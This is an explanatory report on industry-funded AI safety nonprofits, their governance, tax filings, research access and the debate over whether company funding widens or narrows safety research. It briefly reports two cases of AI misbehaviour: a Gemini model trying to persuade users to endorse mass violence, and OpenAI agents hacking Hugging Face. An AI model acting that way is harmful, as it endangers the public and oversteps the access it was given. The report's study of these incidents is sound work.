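# Public and academic access to AI research through industry-funded nonprofits

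## Who the industry-funded bodies are and what access means

AI safety research studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. It covers deliberate misuse (such as getting help with making a biological weapon), loss of human control over a system, and failures in everyday use (such as a hiring tool that discriminates). Universities, governments and charities pay for some of this work. The companies that build the systems also pay for some, both in their own laboratories and through industry-funded nonprofits. An industry-funded nonprofit is a body without owners or profit that gets much or all of its money from companies in the field it studies.

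The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum are two industry-funded bodies that often come up in discussions of AI. The Partnership brings companies together with charities and universities, while the Forum's members are all large AI developers. The AI Safety Fund, which makes grants, is closely linked to the Forum. All three are small compared with the companies behind them, but they matter to outsiders because lawmakers, journalists and academics trying to assess an AI system's risks often depend on what its developers, or bodies close to them, choose to release.

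### Why companies pay through nonprofits

Some safety problems are the same for every developer. A test of whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus takes a lot of expert time to build but can then be used on any company's model, so competitors have reason to share the work. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the 2023 joint announcement by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the new body as roughly this kind of shared effort. The four companies would draw on their combined expertise to advance technical evaluations and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and develop "a public library of solutions" for the industry.

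A joint body also gives rivals a place to exchange information that none of them would post in public. In March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, the member companies signed an agreement to share details of vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The Forum also openly acknowledges a commercial interest, and argued when Amazon and Meta joined that safer AI is also more useful AI. Credibility is probably another reason, since people are less likely to doubt a study of a company's product if it comes from a separate organisation, though how much more trust the study deserves depends on who runs that organisation.

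Companies may also prefer to write standards themselves rather than have a government write them, though a recent case is mixed evidence for this. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that the largest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight. It would be modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. But *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight and changed course after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The plan overlaps with the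 Frontier Model Forum, whose mandates already include support for standards.

### Types of body, by who controls them

Nonprofit status is a poor guide to who controls an organization, because trade associations and charities with independent boards are both nonprofits. Five arrangements are common enough to need separate names.

| Type | Who controls it | Source of money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
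| Membership body | The member companies | Members' fees | Frontier Model Forum |
| Multi-stakeholder body | A board that companies share with other groups | Company and philanthropic gifts | Partnership on AI |
| Pooled grant fund | An administrator acting for several donors | Several companies or philanthropies together | AI Safety Fund |
| Company-linked foundation | The parent company, or trustees it chose | Mainly the parent company | Google.org, Google's charitable arm |
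| Nonprofit doing commissioned work | Its own board, within terms agreed with the funder | Payment for a defined task | SecureBio, a biosecurity group (a close case) |

**The Partnership on AI.** A coalition of technology companies, civil society groups and academic institutions founded the Partnership in 2016, and it was legally formed in 2017. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft made the original multi-year grants, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofit organisations. Each member company makes a yearly contribution. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as an unrestricted gift, meaning money for general work rather than a specific project (US nonprofits also call this general operating support). It says it does this to keep corporate funders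 from gaining undue influence over its agenda or particular programmes.

The directors approve the overall research and strategic framework, but they do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. This rule protects findings from company influence better than it protects the research agenda (the set of questions a field or funder chooses to study). Company directors hold half the seats on the board, and staff choose projects within the framework the board approves.

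Partnership on AI's review of 2025 lists partners as varied as the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, UNICEF and the Korea AI Safety Institute. It also lists five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, all except Anthropic. Corporate sources provided 53% of the Partnership's 2025 revenue and philanthropy 47%. Its publications that year dealt mostly with harm in everyday use: AI-generated media, the effects of AI on workers, discrimination by algorithms, and how companies document the impact of their models after release.

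Its finances have been less steady than the even split suggests. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a compilation of the organisation's tax data, lists revenue of $9.0 million and expenses of $8.4 million for 2024. The Partnership had run a deficit in each of the previous five years. From 2019 to 2023 it spent $7.3 million more than it took in, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. It therefore needs its donors to renew their gifts, even when those gifts carry no conditions.

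**The Frontier Model Forum.** All six of the Forum's directors are officials of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four have job titles in policy or in public or global affairs. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the data site Siviq reproduces. An executive director, Chris Meserole, runs the organisation day to day.

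The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that can build or deploy the most capable models, known as frontier models. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on a range of ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. According to its *Membership* page, applicants must also show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release and that they support AI safety research, including third-party evaluations. They must also commit to at least three years of financial support.

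Members' fees fund the Forum. It reports operating revenue of $2 million for its 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, considerably less than the Partnership's. It also has a narrower focus on severe risks to public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum states that it does not lobby, but it is legally a business league under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, whereas the Partnership is a charity under section 501(c)(3). ProPublica's *The Khronos Group Inc* entry, on another technology industry body, describes such organisations as "created for the improvement of business conditions". Donors can deduct gifts to a charity, but not to a business league, from their taxable income as charitable contributions.

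**The AI Safety Fund.** A pooled fund makes grants with money from several donors. The donors agree on a purpose, and an administrator invites proposals, chooses among them and pays the successful applicants, who don't need to have any contact with the donors. Pooling can put some distance between a company and a researcher who studies its products, but only to the extent that the administrator is independent.

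The AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's four founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) paid into it, as did four philanthropic donors (Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation). Neither the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* web page nor its annual report gives the amount from each donor, so the split between company and philanthropic money is unclear. The web page describes a "$10 million+" initiative, while the annual report puts the total at $12 million.

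The fund has awarded $4 million to 12 recipients and, in a second round in November 2025, more than $5.2 million to 11. The fund's first administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum's board consists entirely of company officials, though the fund's money came partly from philanthropists.

A company-linked foundation can make corporate money harder to recognise. The Partnership on AI's partner list has separate entries for Google, DeepMind and Google.org, and also includes the MetLife Foundation, which the insurer MetLife funds. A gift from such a foundation to a research body could count as philanthropic or corporate. The Partnership publishes its 53% and 47% figures without a rule for classifying these gifts.

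Commissioned work is the opposite of an unrestricted gift, because the funder knows in advance what it will get. SecureBio did something close to commissioned work when its staff used money from the AI Safety Fund to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. The money was technically a grant, which normally leaves the researcher more freedom than a contract does. The most important term in a contract is whether the funder can delay or stop publication.

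### What US tax filings show about donors

Most US tax-exempt organisations must file a public yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. It lists revenue, spending, assets, the names of directors and the pay of senior staff. Most of the financial detail above comes from these returns.

The public copies of these organisations' tax returns mostly omit donors' names. Organisations list large contributors on a separate attachment, Schedule B, and generally do not have to disclose the names and addresses on it, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. For example, the posted copy of Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), which covers calendar year 2024, goes from Schedule A straight to Schedule D, with no list of contributors between them.

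A patient reader can still get something out of Schedule A. To keep its status as a publicly supported charity on the main test, an organisation must draw at least a third of its support from the public over five years, and the formula limits how much any one large donor counts:

public support = (all gifts − the part of each large donor's gifts above 2% of total support) ÷ total support

The cap does not apply to gifts from governments or other publicly supported charities. For 2020 to 2024, the Partnership reported $33.3 million in gifts and $35.0 million in total support, so the cap was about $700,000 per donor. Gifts above the cap came to $15.0 million. The remaining $18.4 million was 52.39% of total support. This percentage is unrelated to the 53% corporate share for 2025. The figures also show that the Partnership relies on large donors, since 45% of all gifts over the five years was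 money above the first $700,000 from a single donor. The schedule does not show whether those donors were companies or private foundations.

Business leagues disclose less. Nossaman's *New IRS Rule Allows Many Nonprofits to Withhold Donor Information*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the IRS decided it did not need the names of large donors to organisations outside section 501(c)(3). Those organisations must still report the amounts of large gifts and keep the donors' names in case the IRS asks, according to another law firm's note, Wiley Rein's *IRS Finalizes Regulations Eliminating Donor Disclosure Requirement for Certain Tax Exempt Organizations*. The rule hardly matters for the Frontier Model Forum, whose first return records $2 million in membership dues and no contributions, and marks Schedule B as not required. The members' names are public, but the return does not show how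 much each company paid.

Private foundations are the main exception to donor secrecy. They must disclose their own donors, and their returns list the grants they make, so a gift that doesn't appear in the recipient's filing may appear in the foundation's. Granted AI, a grant-search service, used such returns to trace about $4 million from four foundations to the Partnership on AI, including $250,000 from the Annie E. Casey Foundation in 2024. Pooled money is harder to trace to a particular donor. The $500,000 that Partnership on AI (2026) announced in May came from Humanity AI, a joint fund of philanthropic donors. Companies that give from their own accounts file no comparable public return, so the tax record shows more about the foundations' share of the Partnership's income than about the companies' share.

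### Degrees of access

"Public access" to research can mean several things, and a body can truthfully claim to provide it while releasing very little. This section distinguishes four degrees of access.

- A public summary gives the conclusions, in a blog post, press release or short brief. A reader learns what the researchers concluded and has to take it on trust.
- A full report adds the methods, the results and the reasoning. A reader can now judge whether the conclusions follow. Open publication means release of a work in full, free for anyone to read.
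- Data and code let another researcher repeat the analysis, look for errors and try different assumptions.
- Use of the model itself lets an outsider run the test again, or design a new one. Access may come through an ordinary chat product, through a programming interface that takes questions in bulk, or through a download of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Companies usually control access to their models, whatever a nonprofit decides to publish. A university team with all the questions from a safety test cannot check a company's reported score unless the company lets the team use the same version of the model, and companies often change and withdraw models.

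Access also depends on who is asking. The Virology Capabilities Test is available only to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on biological risks from AI. Another product of the AI Safety Fund, a collection of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons by the firm Nemesys Insights, was still awaiting an information hazard review when the Forum published its annual report. Such a review checks whether making true information public could help someone cause harm. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: public, shared only with trusted expert networks, and kept private by companies. This reasoning justifies withholding a list of weapons questions better than it justifies withholding a finding that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders who see only the public tier have trouble telling which kind a company has held back.

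### Preprints, peer review and conflicts of interest

Even a full report may have had no independent check. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to other specialists, who look for mistakes and recommend accepting, changing or rejecting it. Reviewers read closely but seldom rerun the experiments, so they catch unclear methods and overstated claims more reliably than faulty data. A preprint is a paper posted publicly before or without peer review. Preprints are normal in AI, where a study can be out of date by the time a journal prints it. Many are excellent, but readers have to do more of the checking themselves. Much of what industry-funded bodies release is neither a preprint nor a journal article. The Forum, for instance, publishes issue briefs and technical reports on its own website, and the organisation decides whether outsiders review such a document first.

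A conflict of interest exists when someone who should judge a matter impartially stands to gain from a particular answer. Having one does not imply misconduct. The usual remedy is for authors to disclose their funders and financial ties so that readers can take them into account. According to its tax return, the Forum's policy requires directors to sign a yearly statement and certain people to disclose financial interests and family relations that could create a conflict. These disclosures are suited to identifying private interests, such as a director's stake in a supplier. The larger interest at the Forum is institutional and already public, since each director represents a company whose products are the subject of the Forum's work.

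### Three views of the arrangement

Supporters argue that company money adds to public knowledge because it pays for tests, data and reports that would otherwise not exist or would stay inside the companies. Critics argue that it narrows what researchers study because funders favour questions they find acceptable, and that honest answers to those questions don't make up for the ones left unstudied. Others would accept the money under conditions such as unrestricted gifts, no funder veto over publication, and full disclosure of who paid how much.

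## The case that company money adds to public knowledge

AI companies have most of the money, models and specialists that safety research needs. Supporters of company funding argue that grants turn some of these resources into work that other people can read and build on. They also claim that much of this work would not otherwise exist. That is hard to test directly, but figures on who else funds safety research provide partial evidence.

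### The argument as funders make it

OpenAI explained why it funds outside research in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that companies are well placed to do studies that need frontier models and a lot of computing power, which outsiders often struggle to carry out. It says companies have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research, and that outside teams can test different assumptions. OpenAI also wants some researchers to work on theory that would still be useful if today's dominant methods stopped working. By this reasoning, grants fund research that the company would probably not do itself.

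Academics who worry about company influence agree that companies have the resources AI research now needs. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that large models require so much data, computing power and talent that the most advanced AI research has moved from universities to private firms. Eastwood, in *Study*, summarises a 2023 paper in *Science*, which found that about 70% of people with a doctorate in AI took jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. In 2021, US agencies outside the Department of Defense gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research, the same amount Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

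None of these academics concludes that companies should pay for outside research. The *Science* paper calls for universities to have enough capacity of their own for public-interest work, such as checking a company's model for unfairness. Chesterman and Loy want universities to concentrate on judging the quality of research instead of competing with corporate laboratories. A reader can agree with supporters about who holds the resources and still prefer that governments buy some of them for universities.

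### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and charities. It launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and public research funders in Britain and Canada. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about 21% of the fund. The other companies' contributions are not public, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from the charitable funding platform Manifund. The full company share could be a good deal higher.

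More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and a Stanford team trying to make the results of training more predictable. These projects are fairly close to the exploratory work OpenAI said it wanted others to do.

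OpenAI says its gift let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already vetted, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. If so, the £5.6 million paid for roughly 12 more projects, since the average grant was about £450,000. That estimate assumes that no other donor would have filled the gap, and the announcements do not identify which projects would have gone unfunded without the gift.

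A government body chose the projects, which keeps companies further from the researchers than in the AI Safety Fund, now managed by the Frontier Model Forum. Still, people with company ties have a role. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Sydney Levine, a Google DeepMind scientist, and Zico Kolter, whom the government describes as a Carnegie Mellon professor, as members of the project's advisory board. Kolter is also a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and chairs its safety committee. The government says the advisory board leads the project, but UK AISI mentions only the reviewers and the moderation board in its account of how it chose the grants.

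The funding was not permanent, despite the broad coalition behind it. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* web page, the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to offer other academic grants.

### AI Forge

In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) have started AI Forge, a programme that uses public money for similar research. It pays university teams to study interpretability (why a model behaves as it does), control, and robustness against deliberate attack. The programme is officially meant to fill a gap in what companies do. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), says that military and intelligence uses raise problems with no immediate commercial payoff, which are therefore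 "underfunded and under-explored".

AI Forge projects last 12 months, and the first cycle capped each budget at $1.5 million, according to the programme's website. Teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone reuse the work. That is a firmer commitment to public access than appears in the Alignment Project's announcements, which describe money, computing power and expert advice but no duty to publish. In August 2026 the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes, so the effect of its licensing rule is not yet known. A second cycle has since added a fourth research area, assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change.

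Companies still have a part in DARPA's AI Forge programme. Eight leading developers joined AI officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies at the January 2026 workshop where participants agreed on the research challenges. The programme also gives universities access to frontier-scale models and computing power. On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA offers companies a chance to help shape how future AI systems are verified and to draw on university talent. Public funding can therefore replace a company's grant while researchers still need the company's models and the company still influences the questions they study. AI Forge is also limited to national security problems and US universities, so it does not cover most research on everyday harms.

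### How the amounts compare

Manifund also runs Trace, a public database of AI safety grants. Trace listed $2.8 billion in funding when it opened in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace* (2026), and $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants by 1 November. Some of that increase probably reflects better coverage rather than new giving.

Trace is better for finding individual grants than for working out how much of the total came from companies. According to Manifund's *Trace* page, AI software assigned most of the topic labels, and some totals are guesses. The database itemises only 9% of an estimated $47 million from one donor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Its listed sources cover many foundations and charities as well as UK AISI, but none is devoted to companies' direct gifts or to US agencies such as NSF. A low company total in Trace would therefore be weak evidence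 that companies give little.

The figures in the table below come from the funders themselves where possible, and otherwise from Manifund's bulletin. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field.

| Funder | Type of money | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropy | $351 million | Over $1 billion (forecast) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $200 million (early target) |
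| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Philanthropy | $35 million | $64 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Philanthropy | No annual figure | About $100 million (plan) |
| OpenAI Foundation | Company-linked foundation | $0 | $250 million (estimate) |
| AI Safety Fund | Companies and philanthropy | Over $5.2 million | No new grants by November |
| OpenAI, to the Alignment Project | Company | — | $7.5 million |
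| Mercor, an AI training-data company | Company | — | $5 million (pledge) |
| Nvidia, a chipmaker | Company | — | Computing worth $250 million, over five years |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropy | Over £15 million at launch | £27 million in total |
| AI Forge | Government | — | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle |

The table's rows overlap in places and mix payments with commitments and plans, so their sum would be misleading. The differences in scale are too large for these problems to explain. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in August 2026. That is about $11 million a day, nearly as much as the roughly $12 million the AI Safety Fund has raised since 2023. The two company cash gifts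 in the table total $12.5 million, a little over 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year.

That comparison omits several kinds of company spending. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic gave undisclosed sums to the Alignment Project, and companies fund the Frontier Model Forum and provide about half of the Partnership on AI's funding. The figures also exclude safety research inside the companies, which may well cost more than all their outside grants. Nvidia's pledge is also large, at $50 million a year if the company spreads it evenly, but it consists of computing time for UK research and can't pay salaries.

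Government money is harder to total because the Alignment Project's £27 million includes company and charitable gifts, and AI Forge's published terms set a limit for each project but don't give an overall budget. Even so, nothing in either programme suggests that public grants for this research come close to Coefficient's budget.

Philanthropy also pays for work that can embarrass a company. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to the nonprofit FAR.AI. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini model would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when asked directly. After FAR.AI disclosed the problem, Google built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The grant funds manipulation tests for the EU's AI regulator.

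### Philanthropy that depends on AI company shares

Much of the expected growth in philanthropic funding comes from the AI industry, although the table shows philanthropy as a separate source. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away across all causes, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Facebook's parent company, Meta, is now a frontier developer. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre on philanthropy, that other donors contributed over $200 million in 2025. Coefficient is preparing for many more donors.

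Many of the new donors may own shares in AI companies. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give roughly $40 billion a year across all causes. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the money.

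Anthropic went public in November 2026 in a record offering, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The value of a donor's planned gift of shares could have changed greatly within those two weeks.

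Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of AI companies. Stan's example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that received $36 million from Coefficient. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The argument applies better to future funding than to existing grants, since Coefficient made the Redwood grant before the IPOs. But Coefficient says it is building up the field now partly so that organisations can use the new money when it arrives. Organisations that expand in expectation of that money could be in trouble if it doesn't arrive.

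Coefficient's largest AI safety grant shows how this might happen. In July 2026 Coefficient announced $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and computing needs. Resolution wants to bring theory and careful experiments closer to the pace and resources of company laboratories. It will pay well above normal nonprofit and academic salaries, though it cannot match the shares companies give their staff.

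The grant is good evidence that a large research group can start without a gift from an AI company, and it took only six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. But Coefficient is Resolution's only initial funder, and Resolution expects to need more money later from a mix of sources. It names the OpenAI Foundation and donors enriched by Anthropic's listing as possible new funders for the field. Some of the grant will also pay for AI models to help with the research, so part of it may go to AI companies.

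The OpenAI Foundation has a much more direct link to a company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation received a 26% stake in the business, then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents this link as an advantage because the Foundation can spend more on good causes as the company succeeds.

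The same link gives the Foundation a reason to avoid harming the company. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion on paper. That is more than the $1 billion minimum that Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, planned to invest across all its programmes over the following year (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). Those programmes include disease research, jobs and AI safety, and Taylor promised that the safety programme would support independent testing. A test that revealed a serious flaw in an OpenAI product could lower both the company's share price and the Foundation's future budget.

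The Foundation legally controls the company because it appoints and can replace the company's directors, but the two boards were almost the same at the time of the reorganisation. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also sat on the company's board. Kolter was the exception, and a second director was due to leave the company's board within a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* quotes Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition that monitors OpenAI, who asked whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

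A published list of grants would help answer Aguilar. In June 2026 the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, the programme that includes model safety, biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By 1 November it had not published the list, according to Manifund. The comparison between funders also depends on whether the Foundation's money counts as company money. If it does, the $250 million that Manifund estimates for 2026 raises the identifiable company cash in the table from $12.5 million to more than $260 million.

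### How funders answer doubts about independence

In response to these concerns, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and described its prospective Anthropic donors as separate individuals. He also said that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. In October 2026, Coefficient announced that it and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would, by default, give away their stakes in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect.

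That rule covers Coefficient's own investments but, as Manifund describes it, not shares that donors hold personally. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic stock would still lose money if new regulation hurt the company. Individual donors may disagree with the company that made them rich, and some might fund its critics. But Coefficient could lose donors if it funded work that many of them disliked, even if none of them asked it to stop.

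The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, has a stricter policy. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and none of its more than a dozen donors dominates. It plans to raise about $100 million in 2026, which suggests that a funder can refuse this money and still operate on a large scale. But Astralis is about a tenth the size of Coefficient's AI safety programme, and most of the field could not currently move to funders with similar rules.

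### If the company money stopped

Other donors could easily afford to replace the companies' known cash gifts to nonprofit safety research, but it is less clear whether they would. Coefficient says it turns down good proposals to concentrate on its priorities, and that staff time limits it more than money does. A researcher who lost a company grant would still need to find a grantmaker with an interest in the subject and time to read the proposal.

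Whether other funders would replace lost company money probably depends on the subject. The largest philanthropic funders in the table concentrate on catastrophic risks, where a good project has several places to apply. The Partnership on AI works mainly on harms in everyday use, and losing its company money would be a serious problem even in a year when total AI safety funding was growing quickly.

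It also matters why the money stopped. If companies decided to give less, philanthropists could step in. If AI company shares collapsed, corporate gifts and donations from AI wealth would probably fall together, and the OpenAI Foundation would have less to spend.

Grant totals do not show how much research company money adds, because they leave out projects that failed to get it. The effect could be measured by following applicants to the Alignment Project, which shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. That left 41 teams with developed plans and no grant from this fund. If most of the teams that narrowly missed out found money elsewhere and did the work, OpenAI's contribution probably had more effect on who funded the research than on what researchers learned. If most of them gave up, supporters would have much better evidence than they have now that company money adds to public knowledge.

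## The case that company money narrows what is studied

Critics worry that company money can make research as a whole lopsided, even if every study it pays for is honest and useful. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) make this case about technology companies in general, including AI developers, in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. They argue that most of the ways companies influence research involve no fraud, and they do not accuse researchers who take the money of misconduct. They also do not want universities to cut all ties with industry, since some important data exist only inside companies.

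The argument rests mainly on four mechanisms. A company, or a body it funds, can choose which topics to pay for and pick researchers whose methods already suit it. Researchers who receive its grants can become cautious for fear of losing the next one, and supporting respected people can make the company look more credible.

### Choosing the topics

A grant programme usually starts with a call for proposals listing the problems the funder wants studied. Researchers with other interests can stay away or change their ideas to fit. Even a perfectly fair review panel cannot choose a study that nobody submitted. A fund with the Frontier Model Forum's focus on weapons and cyberattacks, for example, would probably attract few proposals on discrimination in hiring.

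The wording of a topic matters too. *The tech industry controls CS conference funding*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), gives the example of privacy, which a company may define differently from a consumer advocate. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes a workshop organised by Google researchers that dealt more with protecting data from attackers than with privacy as a human right. Both are real problems, but a company can protect data from attackers without collecting any less of it.

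A company can also fund sound research on causes of a harm other than its own product. Coca-Cola funded studies of the link between inactivity and obesity, and Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels that discourage users from sharing false posts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction". The findings may be correct and helpful, but they shift attention from how the company designed its product to what users do.

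Sometimes the data a company shares limit which questions researchers can study. In a project with the Center for Open Science, Meta agreed to give four academic laboratories data on its teenage users, but the laboratories may not ask for the specific content those teenagers saw. They therefore cannot detect harm from that content. AI researchers have a similar problem when a company lets them question a model but does not let them see its training data.

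### Choosing the researchers

To see how selection works, suppose twenty research groups study whether a type of AI product harms its users. Ten groups use a method that finds harm in 60% of studies, and the other ten use a method that finds it in 20%. Each group runs ten studies. A company then funds the ten groups whose method finds harm less often, and those groups triple their output.

| | Studies with the 60% method | Studies with the 20% method | All studies | Studies reporting harm |
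|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before company money | 100 | 100 | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| After company money | 100 | 300 | 400 | 120 (30%) |

A policymaker who asks what share of the 400 studies found harm will get a lower figure than before, even though no researcher has committed misconduct or changed methods. The number of studies that report harm has risen from 80 to 120, which supporters of company funding could fairly count as a gain. A careful reviewer who realised that the method mattered could correct for the lower share by reporting the two methods separately, which would again give 60% and 20%.

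The example does not show which method is better. If the 60% method raises a lot of false alarms, the company's money has made the published record more accurate. The critics argue that the company chose the method because it suited the company, so any gain in accuracy would be luck.

The effect can also outlast the money. Suppose newcomers learn their methods from existing groups in proportion to how much each group publishes. Three quarters of the studies now use the 20% method, so once newcomers have replaced all twenty groups, about fifteen will use it. If the company then stopped paying and each group went back to ten studies, still only 60 of the 200 studies (30%) would report harm.

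*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that this process contributed to a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A Harvard group around Bernard Lown gave them only to high-risk patients and judged them by whether patients survived, which takes years. Joel Morganroth, Robert Winkle and others measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which takes days or weeks.

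Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. The quicker measure gradually became standard, even among researchers without company money. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

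Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid for his work, so the money did not change his mind. Several company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs' danger. But the field corrected itself only after doctors had prescribed the drugs widely.

AI research also has quick and slow measures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that researchers can run a benchmark in a laboratory, while most of AI's effects on society are much harder to study and so more likely to be neglected. This imbalance would exist without company money, but a funder that preferred quick tests would make it worse.

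### The model of industrial selection

Holman and Bruner built a computer model, based on earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, to check that selection alone could mislead honest researchers. In the model, twenty researchers repeatedly choose between two treatments. Treatment A, which represents giving no drug, has a true success rate of 50%, and treatment B, the drug, has a true success rate of 45%. Each researcher tries whichever treatment seems better, counts the successes, and updates their beliefs using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The researchers also learn from the results of colleagues in their network.

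Each researcher has a slightly different method, so the same drug can look better to one than to another. The model draws each person's apparent success rates at random from a bell curve centred on the true rate. The company then funds a researcher if:

apparent success rate of the drug > true success rate + T

Here T is a threshold that the modellers set. With T at 0.03, the company funds anyone whose method makes the drug appear to work more than 48% of the time. Researchers begin with between 50 and 100 trials per round, and company funding adds a fixed number, such as 20 or 100. From time to time one researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there. The chance of copying a given researcher is:

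that researcher's output ÷ total output of all existing researchers

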